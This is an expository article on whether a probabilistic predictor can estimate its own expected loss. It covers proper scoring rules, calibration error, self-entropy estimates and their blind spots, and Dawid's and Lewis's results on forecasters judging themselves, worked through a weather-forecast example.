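# Can a Predictor Estimate Its Own Loss?

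## Predicted probabilities, losses and calibration

A probabilistic predictor takes an input and returns a probability for each possible outcome. For example, a weather service might give a 70% chance of rain, or an image classifier might put 0.7 on "cat". Once the outcome is known, a numerical penalty called the loss measures how far off the prediction was. Often, though, someone needs to estimate the loss on a particular input before the outcome is known. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) call this task loss prediction in *When does a predictor know its own loss?* Any predictor that outputs probabilities already provides one estimate, which is the loss it would incur on average if its own probabilities were true. Probabilities can be correct in more than one sense, and whether this estimate should be trusted depends on the sense in which they are correct.

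The simplest setting has two labels. The input $x$ is everything on record about a given day, and the label $y$ is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. A predictor is a rule $p$ that assigns to each input a probability $p(x)$ that the label is 1. The true conditional probability, $p^*(x)$, is the actual chance of rain given that input. Gopalan and Hu (2025) stress in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that nobody observes $p^*$. We see only whether it rained, not how likely rain was, and most of the difficulties with self-estimates follow from this.

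### Losses, and what makes a loss proper

Three losses recur in the literature. Squared loss, also known as the Brier score, is the squared gap between label and forecast. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the label that occurred. Zero-one loss first turns the forecast into a flat call (rain, if the probability is above one half) and then charges 1 for a wrong call and nothing for a right one. For a forecast of 70% the three come to:

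| Loss | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Log | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| Zero-one | 0 | 1 |

Conventions vary a little. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) sums the squared gap over all the labels, which doubles the figures in the first row when there are two labels.

The losses differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. Squared loss on a binary label never exceeds 1, while log loss grows without limit as the probability on the true label approaches zero. The two losses can therefore rank the same forecasters differently. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) compared four institutions' day-ahead forecasts of solar flares in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*. By mean squared loss, the Korean Space Weather Agency (0.184) did slightly better than Trinity College Dublin (0.193). By mean log loss, the Korean forecasts came last with an infinite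 score, because at least once they gave probability zero to the outcome that occurred. A forecast's expected error is therefore defined only once a loss has been chosen.

Not every penalty is a sensible pick. Suppose the true chance of rain is 80% and the penalty is the plain absolute gap between label and forecast. A forecaster who honestly states 80% pays 0.32 on average, and one who states 100% pays only 0.20, so exaggeration is rewarding. A loss is *proper* if this cannot happen, that is, if no stated probability has a lower expected loss than the true one. It is *strictly* proper if every other statement does worse. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. They credit the first clear statement of it to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, better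 known as the designer of the programming language Lisp. (Statisticians mostly say "scoring rule" where machine learning says "loss". Some, such as Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat the score as a reward, so their inequalities point the other way.)

Squared loss passes the test, and the proof takes two lines. Let the true chance of rain be $p^*$ and let the forecaster state $q$. Averaging over wet and dry outcomes, and then rearranging:

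$$\mathbb{E}[(y-q)^2] = p^*(1-q)^2 + (1-p^*)\,q^2$$

$$\phantom{\mathbb{E}[(y-q)^2]} = p^*(1-p^*) + (q-p^*)^2$$

The forecaster controls only $q$, which now appears only in the last term, and that term is zero exactly when $q = p^*$. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) lists the same two quantities for the Brier score. The term $p^*(1-p^*)$ is the expected loss due to chance, which even a forecaster who gives the true probability incurs. The term $(q-p^*)^2$ is the loss due to the forecaster's own error. We can observe only the sum of the two in the losses. A classifier with a mean Brier score of 0.15 might be the best possible for its problem, or it might be a poor classifier on a problem that involves little chance, as Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) point out in *Beyond calibration*.

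Log loss is also strictly proper. Zero-one loss is proper, but not strictly. If the true chance of rain is 90%, forecasts of 60%, 70% and 90% all lead to a prediction of rain, so they have the same expected zero-one loss. A predictor can therefore have the lowest possible error rate and still output poor probabilities.

### Calibration

Because we cannot observe $p^*$, we can check forecasts only in groups. For example, we can take all the days on which the forecaster said 70% and compute the fraction that were wet. A predictor is *calibrated* if, for every value $v$ it outputs, a fraction $v$ of the inputs given that probability have $y=1$, that is, $\mathbb{E}[y \mid p(x)=v] = v$.

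Calibration helps anyone who acts on forecasts. Gopalan and Hu use the example of an umbrella. Suppose that carrying one on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1 and going without one on a wet day incurs a loss of 0.9. If the user knows the true probability of rain, the best policy is to carry the umbrella whenever that probability is at least 10%. Gopalan and Hu show that the same threshold is still best when the user has only a calibrated forecast, so the user can act as if the forecast were the true probability without knowing whether it is.

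But a forecaster can easily be calibrated without being useful. One who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day of the year is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be rainy. Two calibrated forecasters can even give 60% and 30% for the same day without contradiction, since each number is the frequency of rain over a different set of days.

The usual measure of departure from calibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. At each forecast value, take the absolute gap between the value and the observed frequency of the label; then average the gaps, weighting each value by how often the predictor uses it:

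$$\mathrm{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[y \mid p(x)] - p(x)\,\big|$$

If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on 200 days and it rains on 120 of them, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.1. Real predictors rarely output exactly the same number twice, so people sort the predictions into bins (0.6 to 0.7, 0.7 to 0.8 and so on) and compare the average prediction with the observed frequency in each bin. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used this method, which is still in use, to compare two image classifiers that are now outdated, an older one with five layers and a newer one with 110. The five-layer network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

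With more than two labels, "calibrated" can mean different things. Guo and colleagues consider only the label the network ranks highest, and require, for example, that about 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 be correct. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this top-label calibration and distinguish it from joint calibration, which requires the whole vector of probabilities to match the frequencies. A network can be top-label calibrated even when the smaller probabilities in its output are very inaccurate.

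Small differences in reported ECE are hard to interpret because ECE can jump when predictions barely change. Gopalan and Hu give an example with two equally common inputs, one whose label is always 0 and one whose label is always 1. A predictor that gives 0.5 to both is calibrated, so its ECE is zero. If the predictions change to 0.499 and 0.501, each moves slightly closer to its label, yet ECE jumps to 0.499 because each predicted value now belongs to a single input, and the label frequencies for those inputs are 0 and 1. Binning does not fix this, since whether the two predictions share a bin depends on whether the number of bins is odd or even. Smooth calibration error, an alternative that changes only gradually as predictions shift, stays near zero for both predictors.

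### Two hundred days at 70%

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 200 days. The wind is from the west on 100 of those days, when the true chance is 90%, and from the east on the other 100, when the true chance is 50%. If it rains as often as these chances imply, 90 of the west-wind days and 50 of the east-wind days are wet, which is 140 of the 200 days, or 70%.

The forecaster has used only one value, and the observed frequency matches it, so the calibration is perfect and the ECE is zero. Yet the forecast is off by 20 percentage points every day, too low when the wind is from the west and too high when it is from the east, and these errors cancel when all the days are counted together.

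The error rate would not reveal the forecaster's shortcoming either. A 70% forecast counts as a prediction of rain. That is the right prediction on west-wind days, and on east-wind days, when the chance of rain is 50%, either prediction is equally good. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities would therefore be wrong just as often in the long run.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues construct a similar classifier. It outputs only two scores, 0.2 and 0.7, is calibrated at both, and makes the best possible decisions, yet its score differs from the true probability at every input. They also give a medical example, in which a calibrated model assigns a 60% risk of cancer to a group of patients, and 60% of them do have cancer. The group might consist of two equal halves, one in which every patient has cancer and one in which only 20% do. A doctor would want to treat the two halves very differently,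 but the model gives them the same score.

Tallying the days separately for each wind direction exposes the weather forecaster's error. With one wind, 90 of 100 days were wet, and with the other, 50 of 100 were, but the forecast was 70% for all of them. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection, so it would rule out this forecaster if the collection included the wind directions. Someone with no record of the wind could not detect the error, because they would see 140 wet days out of 200, which is the number expected if the true chance of rain were 70% every day.

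### What an estimate of the loss is for

The loss on a single prediction depends partly on chance. If the forecast is 70%, the squared loss is 0.09 when the event happens and 0.49 when it doesn't, and nobody can know in advance which it will be. The sensible target is therefore the expected loss over the possible labels, given the input.

Gollakota and colleagues have in mind a now common arrangement, in which one company trains a large model and many customers apply it to tasks and data that the company never saw. A customer would like to know on which inputs the model does badly, and can put the knowledge to work in several ways. One is to abstain. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, study classifiers that attach a confidence score to each prediction and withhold the prediction if the score falls below a threshold. Another is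 to hand the input over, to a stronger model or to a person. Guo and colleagues wanted a diagnostic network to pass its doubtful cases to doctors, and a self-driving car to brake on the evidence of its other sensors when its camera network is unsure. The estimate can also guide the collection of data, since the inputs with high expected loss are natural candidates for the next round of labelling. (Only up to a point: if the loss is high because the outcome is close to a coin toss, more labels will not bring it down.)

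These uses make different demands on the estimate, and it is easy to satisfy one while failing another. Someone who has to budget for a model's mistakes over a year needs the right *average loss*. Individual estimates may be off, so long as the errors cancel. A clinic that buys a second opinion whenever the expected loss exceeds the price of the opinion needs the right *loss on each input*, in the right units. A clinic with staff to re-read exactly fifty scans a day needs only the right *order of inputs by risk*, so that it can send the fifty worst. (Order by risk is not the same as order by probability. For a forecaster with the true probabilities, the risky days are those near 50%, and a 5% day is as safe as a 95% day.)

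Estimates that are right on every input also have the right average and the right order, but estimates can have the right average, the right order or both and still be wrong on some inputs. Suppose the expected losses on three inputs are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Estimates of 0.3 for all three have the right average but do not rank the inputs. Estimates of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 rank the inputs correctly, but their average is too low by a factor of ten. Estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 have the right average and the right order but are wrong on every input.

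Engineers often repair an overconfident classifier by rescaling its scores after training, which changes their sizes but keeps their order the same or nearly the same. Rabanser and Papernot found, on synthetic data and on vision and language benchmarks, that this improves calibration but does little for abstaining, because abstaining depends on which inputs rank lowest and rescaling rarely changes the ranking. Dimitriadis and colleagues similarly recommend evaluating forecasts with separate diagrams for calibration, for how well the forecasts distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, and for overall loss. They argue that a single number prevents detailed analysis.

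In the weather example, any estimate of loss based on the 70% alone is the same for all 200 days. It therefore cannot rank an east-wind day, when the forecaster's prediction of rain is wrong half the time, above a west-wind day, when it is wrong one time in ten. Recalibrating the 70% would not help, because the new number would also be the same every day.

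## How a predicted distribution gives an estimate of the loss

A forecast of 70% already contains an estimate of its own loss. If the true chance of rain really is 70%, the squared losses of 0.09 on wet days and 0.49 on dry days average out to

$$0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21.$$

This average is the *self-estimate*, the expected loss of a prediction when the label follows the predicted probabilities. Gollakota and colleagues define it through an imaginary copy of the data, which keeps every real input $x$ but replaces its label with a random one that is 1 with probability $p(x)$. Computing the estimate requires only the forecast and the loss function, without labels or training, so anyone who receives the forecast can compute it for any loss they choose.

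### Formulas for the common losses

Write $\ell(y,p)$ for the loss when the forecast is $p$ and the label is $y$. With two labels the self-estimate is

$$H(p) = p\,\ell(1,p) + (1-p)\,\ell(0,p).$$

For squared loss, the self-estimate is $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$. For log loss, it is the entropy of the forecast, information theory's standard measure of how uncertain a distribution is. Gollakota and colleagues use the term "entropy" for every proper loss and call the self-estimate the self-entropy predictor. For zero-one loss, it is 1 minus the top probability, which is the predicted chance that the label differs from the one the forecaster chose.

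| Loss | Two labels | At 70% | Several labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | $p(1-p)$ | 0.21 | $1-\sum_j p_j^2$ |
| Log | $-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$ | 0.611 | $-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j$ |
| Zero-one | $\min(p,\,1-p)$ | 0.30 | $1-\max_j p_j$ |

(The log figures are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The last column uses the squared loss summed over all the labels, hence twice $p(1-p)$ when there are two.)

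With two labels, all three formulas give zero for a forecast of 0% or 100% and peak at 50%. The self-estimate therefore measures how hedged a forecast is. A classifier that puts all its probability on one label for every image has a self-estimate of zero, even if half its answers are wrong.

With several labels, the choice of loss determines which predicted probabilities matter. Suppose a classifier gives one image 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox, and another image 0.7 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0 for fox. The zero-one self-estimate is 0.3 for both images. The log self-estimates are 0.802 and 0.611, because log loss also depends on how the classifier divides the remaining 0.3. A network whose top probabilities are right but whose small ones are poor can therefore estimate its error rate well but its log loss badly.

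Forecasts of a quantity work in much the same way. A forecaster of tomorrow's temperature might state a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. If the temperature has that mean and variance, the expected squared error of the mean is $\sigma^2$, so the stated variance is the self-estimate. If the forecast is a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the self-estimate under log loss is $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\sigma^2)$. Meteorologists often use the continuous ranked probability score, which integrates the Brier score of the forecast for "below $x$ degrees" over all thresholds $x$. Gneiting and Raftery show that the expected value of this score under the forecast is half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast, which is $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ for a normal distribution. A normal forecast with a standard deviation of 2 degrees therefore gives a self-estimate of 4 square degrees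 under squared error, 2.11 nats under log loss, or 1.13 degrees under the continuous ranked probability score.

Squared error depends only on the stated mean, so it is proper but not strictly proper, and the forecaster can state any variance without a penalty. The self-estimate is then reliable only to the extent that the forecaster has some other reason to get the variance right. Adding the stated variance to the loss makes things worse. Gneiting and Raftery examine a published criterion of this form, the predictive model choice criterion, and find it improper because the best strategy is to state a variance of zero, which makes the self-estimate zero too. Log loss and the continuous ranked probability score do penalise a wrong variance.

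Some models don't output a distribution. Gollakota and colleagues mention image segmentation, where a model marks the region an object occupies and may not provide the probabilities needed to compute a self-estimate.

### One curve behind every proper loss

The function $H$ gives the self-estimate, and for a proper loss it also determines the whole loss function. A picture with straight lines shows why.

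If the forecast is fixed at 70% and the true chance of rain is $q$, the expected squared loss is $0.09q + 0.49(1-q)$, or $0.49 - 0.4q$, which is a straight line in $q$. At $q = 0.7$ its height is 0.21, the self-estimate. Every other forecast has its own line, with a slope equal to the loss on a wet day minus the loss on a dry day. Because the loss is proper, no line is lower at any given $q$ than the line for the forecast $q$, whose height there is $H(q)$. The curve $H$ is therefore the lower edge of all the lines, and each line touches it at its own forecast.

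Two facts follow. The lower edge of a set of straight lines can only bend downwards, so $H$ is concave. And where $H$ is smooth, a line that touches it without crossing must be its tangent, so the slope of the line is the derivative $H'(p)$:

$$\ell(1,p) - \ell(0,p) = H'(p).$$

With only two labels, any loss equals its self-estimate plus $(y-p)$ times this difference, because two points fix a straight line. Properness adds that the difference is the slope of $H$. The result is the representation

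$$\ell(y,p) = H(p) + (y-p)\,H'(p).$$

Waghmare and Ziegel trace this form, for any finite number of labels, to McCarthy's 1956 paper and to a 1971 paper by the statistician Leonard Savage. Gneiting and Raftery gave it a rigorous proof that also covers forecasts of continuous quantities. (Their curve is convex, because they work with rewards.)

The construction also runs backwards. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, state that any concave function on the interval from 0 to 1 is the self-estimate of some proper loss. If the function is differentiable, the two branches of that loss are

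$$\ell(0,p) = H(p) - p\,H'(p), \qquad \ell(1,p) = H(p) + (1-p)\,H'(p).$$

If $H(p) = p(1-p)$, the slope is $1-2p$, and these formulas give $p^2$ and $(1-p)^2$, which is squared loss again. For log loss, the slope of $H$ is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$.

The zero-one curve, $\min(p, 1-p)$, consists of two straight pieces that meet at $p = 1/2$. Forecasts of 60% and 90% lie on the same piece and share a tangent, so they incur the same loss for each outcome. Zero-one loss is therefore not strictly proper, because a loss is strictly proper exactly when its curve has no straight pieces. The curve has no derivative at its peak, so any line through the peak that never falls below the curve can serve as the tangent there.

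With more than two labels, the forecast is a vector $\mathbf{p}$, $H$ is a surface over such vectors, and the single slope becomes a vector $h_{\mathbf{p}}$ with one slope for each label. The loss when label $j$ occurs is $H(\mathbf{p}) + \langle h_{\mathbf{p}}, \mathbf{e}_j - \mathbf{p}\rangle$, where $\mathbf{e}_j$ has a 1 in place $j$ and zeros elsewhere, and the angle brackets denote the dot product.

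### How far the self-estimate misses

Moving $H(p)$ to the other side of the representation gives

$$\ell(y,p) - H(p) = (y-p)\,H'(p).$$

The left side is the error of the self-estimate on a single input. The right side is the error of the forecast, $y-p$, times a slope computed from the forecast. For a 70% forecast of rain under squared loss, the slope is $-0.4$, so the realised loss is 0.12 below the self-estimate if it rains and 0.28 above it if it stays dry. Anyone who can predict these deviations can also predict something about $y-p$, which should be impossible if the probabilities are right. Gollakota and colleagues build on this to connect any improvement on the self-estimate with a group of inputs on which the predictor is miscalibrated.

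Chance accounts for part of each deviation. To remove it, average over the labels that could occur for a given input, which replaces $y$ by the true conditional probability $p^*$. The true expected loss is

$$L(p^*;p) = H(p) + (p^*-p)\,H'(p).$$

In the picture, this is the height at $p^*$ of the line that touches the curve at $p$. It is the best possible estimate of a predictor's loss on an input, but nobody can use the formula directly because it contains $p^*$, which is unknown.

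The formula does show which way the self-estimate errs. Under squared loss and log loss, the slope is negative for forecasts above 50% and positive for forecasts below it. An overconfident predictor therefore underestimates its loss, as when it forecasts 90% and the true probability is 70%. An underconfident predictor overestimates its loss, as when it forecasts 70% and the true probability is 90%.

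The relative error in the self-estimate can be large when a forecast is close to certainty. Suppose a forecaster says 99% and the true probability is 97%. Under squared loss, the self-estimate is 0.0099 and the true expected loss is 0.0295, about three times as much. Under log loss, the figures are 0.056 and 0.148. The two-point difference hardly matters to most people who read the forecast, but someone who uses the self-estimate to plan for mistakes will prepare for far too few.

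For the forecaster who says 70% on all 200 days, the gap $p^*-p$ is $0.2$ with a west wind and $-0.2$ with an east wind. Under squared loss,

$$\text{west: } 0.21 + 0.2\times(-0.4) = 0.13, \qquad \text{east: } 0.21 - 0.2\times(-0.4) = 0.29.$$

For log loss the slope at 70% is $\ln(3/7)$, or about $-0.847$, and the same calculation gives:

| Loss | Slope at 70% | Self-estimate | True expected loss, west wind | True expected loss, east wind |
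|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | −0.4 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Log (nats) | −0.847 | 0.611 | 0.441 | 0.780 |

Averaged over all the days, the true expected squared loss is 0.21 and the true expected log loss is 0.611, the same as the self-estimates. The forecaster is calibrated at 70%, so the errors $p^*-p$ average to zero. The error in each loss estimate is $p^*-p$ times a slope that is the same every day, so it averages to zero too. On any single day, however, the squared-loss estimate is off by 0.08, and the true expected squared loss is more than twice as high on east-wind days as on west-wind days.

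### Blind spots

The error of the self-estimate is a product, so it is zero if either factor is zero. It is zero on average when the probability is right, and it is also zero when $H'(p) = 0$, however wrong the probability may be. Gollakota and colleagues call such a value of $p$ a *blind spot*. The slope $H'(p)$ is the difference between the losses for the two labels, so a blind spot is a forecast with the same loss for either label.

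Under squared loss the blind spot is 50%. A forecaster who says 50% every day loses 0.25 whether or not it rains. The self-estimate is also 0.25, so it is exactly right every day, even in a desert where it never rains. The probabilities may be worthless, but comparing estimated with realised squared loss could not reveal it. Under log loss the same forecast always gives a loss of 0.693 nats, and with ten labels a forecast of 10% for each always gives 2.303 nats. Under zero-one loss a 50% forecast does not pick either outcome. If a tie counts as a loss of one half, as in the convention that Gneiting and Raftery use, 50% is a blind spot here too.

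Forecasts near a blind spot are nearly as hard to check as forecasts at one. At 52%, the slope of the squared-loss curve is only $-0.04$. The self-estimate is 0.2496, and the true expected loss lies between 0.2304 and 0.2704 whatever the true chance of rain. So although calibration is enough to make a self-estimate right on average, an accurate self-estimate doesn't prove calibration, especially for a predictor that mostly outputs values near one half.

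With two labels, a strictly proper loss has at most one blind spot, because its entropy curve has no straight pieces and so is level at no more than one point. A small change in the loss can move that point. Suppose a café owner who uses the forecasts bears the squared loss and also loses 0.4 on every wet day, whatever the forecast. *The geometry of proper scoring rules* includes the general rule that a term that depends only on the outcome changes the entropy but not which forecast is best. Here the entropy curve becomes $p(1-p) + 0.4p$, which is level at 70%. The forecaster who says 70% every day now gives the café owner a loss of 0.49 on wet days (0.09 plus 0.4) and 0.49 on dry days. The self-estimate is also 0.49, so it is right on all 200 days, although the forecast is still 20 percentage points off each day.

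The forecaster who always says 50% loses this protection under the café owner's loss. The self-estimate is 0.45, but the average loss is 0.61 in a place where it rains on 90% of days. As a remedy, Gollakota and colleagues suggest checking a predictor with a few strictly proper losses that miss different errors.

### Losses on actions

Many users of a forecast choose an action, and their loss depends on that action and the outcome, so the forecast affects the loss only through the action they choose. In the umbrella example from Gopalan and Hu, the loss is 0.1 for carrying an umbrella when it doesn't rain and 0.9 for not having one when it does.

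Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, define the entropy of any decision problem of this kind as the smallest expected loss that any available action can achieve under a given distribution. Carrying the umbrella has an expected loss of $0.1(1-p)$ and leaving it at home has an expected loss of $0.9p$, so the entropy is the smaller of the two. Plotted against $p$, it is again a tent, with its peak at 10%. Someone who trusts a 70% forecast takes the umbrella and expects to lose 0.03.

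The reduction to a proper loss works in general. Let $k(p)$ be the best response to the probability $p$, meaning the action with the lowest expected loss if $p$ is true. The new loss scores the forecast $p$ by the loss of the action it leads to, $\ell(y, k(p))$. Gollakota and colleagues take from Kleinberg and colleagues the result that this new loss is always proper. It is proper because the best response to the true probability has the lowest expected loss, so stating another probability cannot lead to a better action. The representation and everything derived from it therefore apply to the new loss. The umbrella's slope at 70% is $-0.1$, so the true expected loss is 0.01 on west-wind days and 0.05 on east-wind days.

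Even an improper loss on probabilities fits this scheme if we treat the stated probability as an action. For example, if the loss is the absolute difference between the label and the forecast, a predictor who thinks an event has more than a 50% chance of happening minimizes expected loss by stating 100%. The predictor then loses 1 if the event doesn't happen and 0 if it does, which is the same as zero-one loss.

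Under mild conditions, every proper loss for two labels is a weighted mixture of yes-or-no decision problems like the umbrella, according to a theorem that Schervish published in 1989 and Gneiting and Raftery restate. In each problem, a needless precaution brings a loss of $q$ and a missing one a loss of $1-q$, so it is best to act when the probability is at least $q$. The umbrella is the case $q = 0.1$. Squared loss gives every threshold $q$ the same weight. Log loss gives it the weight $1/(q(1-q))$, which grows without limit towards 0 and 1. Log loss punishes confident mistakes so severely because it gives great weight to decisions that depend on whether an event is nearly certain. The self-estimate under squared loss is thus, up to a constant factor, the average loss that users with different thresholds would expect if they trusted the forecast.

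The case is harder when a model outputs only an action, such as the word "cat", without a probability. Gollakota and colleagues show that a suitable probability exists if the model is *swap-optimal*, which means that no fixed rule for exchanging one output for another would lower its loss. An image classifier is not swap-optimal if changing every "cat" to "dog" would lower its loss. The suitable probability is the frequency of the label among all the inputs that receive the same output, and a model is swap-optimal exactly when every output is a best response to its own frequency. Suppose someone leaves the umbrella at home on certain days, and it rains on 20% of them. Their average loss on those days is 0.18, but it would be 0.08 if they carried the umbrella, so they are not swap-optimal.

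Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, show that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule for replacing its stated probabilities with others would lower its expected loss, for any strictly proper loss. If a model outputs only actions, though, its output doesn't include an estimate of the loss, so somebody has to collect labelled examples and count how often each output is right.

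## Why a forecaster cannot find its own error by reflection

Under a strictly proper loss, a forecaster without outcomes can never find a better forecast by comparing the expected loss of its current forecast with that of alternatives. It has to compute each expected loss from its current forecast's probabilities, and under those probabilities the current forecast always has the lowest expected loss.

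### Immodesty

A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70% expects a squared loss of $0.21 + (q-0.7)^2$ from stating $q$. That is 0.21 for a forecast of 70%, and 0.25 for a forecast of either 50% or 90%. The true chance of rain doesn't enter the calculation, because the forecaster uses 70% in its place. The forecaster would expect 70% to have the lowest loss under any strictly proper loss, since by definition the expected loss is lowest when the stated probability is the one used to calculate it.

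The philosopher David Lewis named this property in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971). He called a method of forming probabilities immodest if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any rival, and he thought it unreasonable to adopt any other kind. He hoped the test might pick out one method from a family proposed by Rudolf Carnap, whose members give different weights to an initial guess and to the observed frequency. On Lewis's assumptions exactly one member passed, but sometimes it was the one that ignores the initial guess and so forecasts rain with certainty after a single wet day. Critics soon argued that Lewis had estimated accuracy in the wrong way, and that on a corrected estimate every method in the family passes, so the test can't choose among them.

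Later philosophers turned immodesty into a requirement on the loss. Joyce's *Accuracy and Coherence* is part of a programme that judges degrees of belief by their accuracy, as older epistemology judged plain beliefs by their truth. *Generalized Immodesty Principles in Epistemic Utility Theory* (2023) discusses the principle that rational degrees of belief must expect to do better than any alternatives about the same propositions. If any coherent set of probabilities can be rational, only strictly proper losses satisfy the principle. An improper loss may favour a number other than the forecaster's own probability, but that is not evidence that the probability is wrong. For example, the absolute gap between label and forecast rewards exaggeration even if the forecaster's probability is exactly right.

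An immodest forecaster can still defer to someone with more information. The 70% forecaster can expect a colleague who has seen tonight's satellite pictures to have a lower loss. But the forecaster doesn't know what number the colleague will give, and if the forecaster trusts the colleague, the possible numbers must average 70%. So the forecaster has reason to look at the pictures but should keep the forecast at 70% until then.

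### Certain of being calibrated

A record of past outcomes seems to offer a way out. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), shows that an ideal forecaster cannot use it to discover miscalibration. This forecaster is a coherent Bayesian, who starts with one probability distribution over all possible sequences of events and each day states the probability of rain given everything observed so far. (Probabilities are coherent if they obey the laws of probability, so that nobody can combine bets the forecaster considers fair into a certain loss.)

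Let $y_i$ be 1 if day $i$ is wet and 0 if it is dry, and let $p_i$ be the forecast made the day before. A critic picks a set of test days, with $s_i = 1$ for the days in the set and 0 for the rest, and $n_k$ counts the test days up to day $k$. The critic may use anything the forecaster knows when making the forecast, but not the outcome of the day itself, since otherwise the critic could pick only dry days. Dawid proves that if the test days never run out, the forecaster must give probability one to

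$$\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,(y_i-p_i) \;\to\; 0.$$

If the test days are those with a forecast close to 70%, this is ordinary calibration. They could also be Tuesdays, days after rain or, if the wind is known in advance, days with a west wind. Suppose the forecaster who says 70% every day knows the wind direction but believes it makes no difference. That forecaster is certain that 70% of west-wind days will be wet in the long run, although the true figure is 90%.

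The proof treats forecast errors as winnings in a fair game. Given the past, the forecaster expects $y_i - p_i$ to be zero, because $p_i$ is the forecaster's own expectation of $y_i$. Now divide the error on the first test day by 1, on the second by 2, on the third by 3 and so on, and keep a running total:

$$U_k = \sum_{i\le k,\; s_i=1} \frac{y_i-p_i}{n_i}.$$

This total is a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value, given the past, equals its present value. The steps of a martingale are uncorrelated, so their variances add. A yes-or-no outcome has a variance of at most 1/4, so the variance of $U_k$ is at most $\tfrac14(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots) = \pi^2/24$, about 0.41, for any number of days. A martingale with bounded variance converges to a finite limit with probability one. Kronecker's lemma, a standard fact about series, then implies that the plain average of the errors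 tends to zero.

Every probability in this proof is the forecaster's own, so the proof holds whatever the weather does. Proving that the forecasts will actually be calibrated requires a further assumption. Dawid shows that, under mild conditions, they will be if the forecaster starts with a family of models that includes the true one, rules out no part of that family in advance, and can learn from the data which model is right.

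### Why Dawid called the result destructive

Suppose a forecaster states a median for each day's maximum temperature. Coherence requires the forecaster to treat whether each day exceeds its median as an independent toss of a fair coin. Even if 80% of a long run of days turn out warmer than their stated medians, a coherent forecaster must still give the next day a 50% chance of exceeding its median. That median already takes the whole record into account, so recalibrating would mean giving the same event two different probabilities on the same information.

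J. M. Harrison's earlier paper *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis* argued that people who are unsure of their own calibration never see two events as independent. But a coherent forecaster with daily feedback has to treat the temperature events as independent. Dawid concludes that in this setting nobody can be both coherent and unsure of their own calibration.

A coherent forecaster gives probability zero to being miscalibrated in the long run, yet forecasters are often miscalibrated, and sensible ones know it. Giving it probability zero violates a form of Cromwell's rule that Dawid accepts, which forbids giving probability zero to any possibility one can't ignore. Dawid calls the implications for the theory of coherence "destructive" and says they have shaken his confidence that the theory applies universally. He recommends treating one's own probabilities like a statistical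 system for medical diagnosis, which doctors use while it works and change when outcomes contradict it. He admits that this is incoherent and that nothing guarantees better forecasts afterwards.

The statistician Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with the paper, accepts the theorem but finds it less troubling. Coherence requires only internal consistency, so someone who is sure of rain on every odd-numbered day and sure of none on even-numbered days is coherent. Kadane also points out that Dawid's forecaster must decide in advance how to respond to every possible observation, including future discoveries in meteorology. No person can make such a complete plan, so a real forecaster who changes course after a bad run is not necessarily violating one.

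Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, give a later result that doesn't depend on a sequence of days. They consider a forecaster who corrects every probability $p$ to $f(p)$ by a fixed rule. Take five events, exactly one of which will happen, each with a probability of 20%. The corrected probabilities must also add up to one, so $f(0.2) = 0.2$. Before the correction, the probability that one of the first four happens is 80%. After it, the probability is $4f(0.2) = 0.8$, so $f(0.8) = 0.8$. The same argument works for every fraction if the forecaster has opinions about enough events. A forecaster therefore can't change every 80% to 70% and remain coherent.

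The proof does not rule out corrections that depend on the event. Someone who predicts rain too often can lower an 80% chance of rain to 70% and raise the 20% chance of a dry day to 30%. The proof also doesn't cover probabilities that were already incoherent, as people's stated probabilities often are. Kadane and Fischhoff warn that correcting these can still make them worse. People tend to be overconfident on hard quizzes and underconfident on easy ones, so a correction learned from one quiz may move the answers to another in the wrong direction.

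Dawid left open whether some coherent distribution might be immune to miscalibration. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) shows that none is. Suppose the chance of rain depends on the forecast. If the forecast is 50% or less, the chance of rain is 50 percentage points higher than the forecast; if the forecast is above 50%, the chance is 100% minus the forecast. It then rains on 70% of the days with a forecast of 20%, and on 30% of the days with a forecast of 70%. The forecast never equals the chance of rain, so any forecaster is miscalibrated in this world. Real weather doesn't react to forecasts, but this example is enough to show that no starting distribution guarantees calibration in every possible world.

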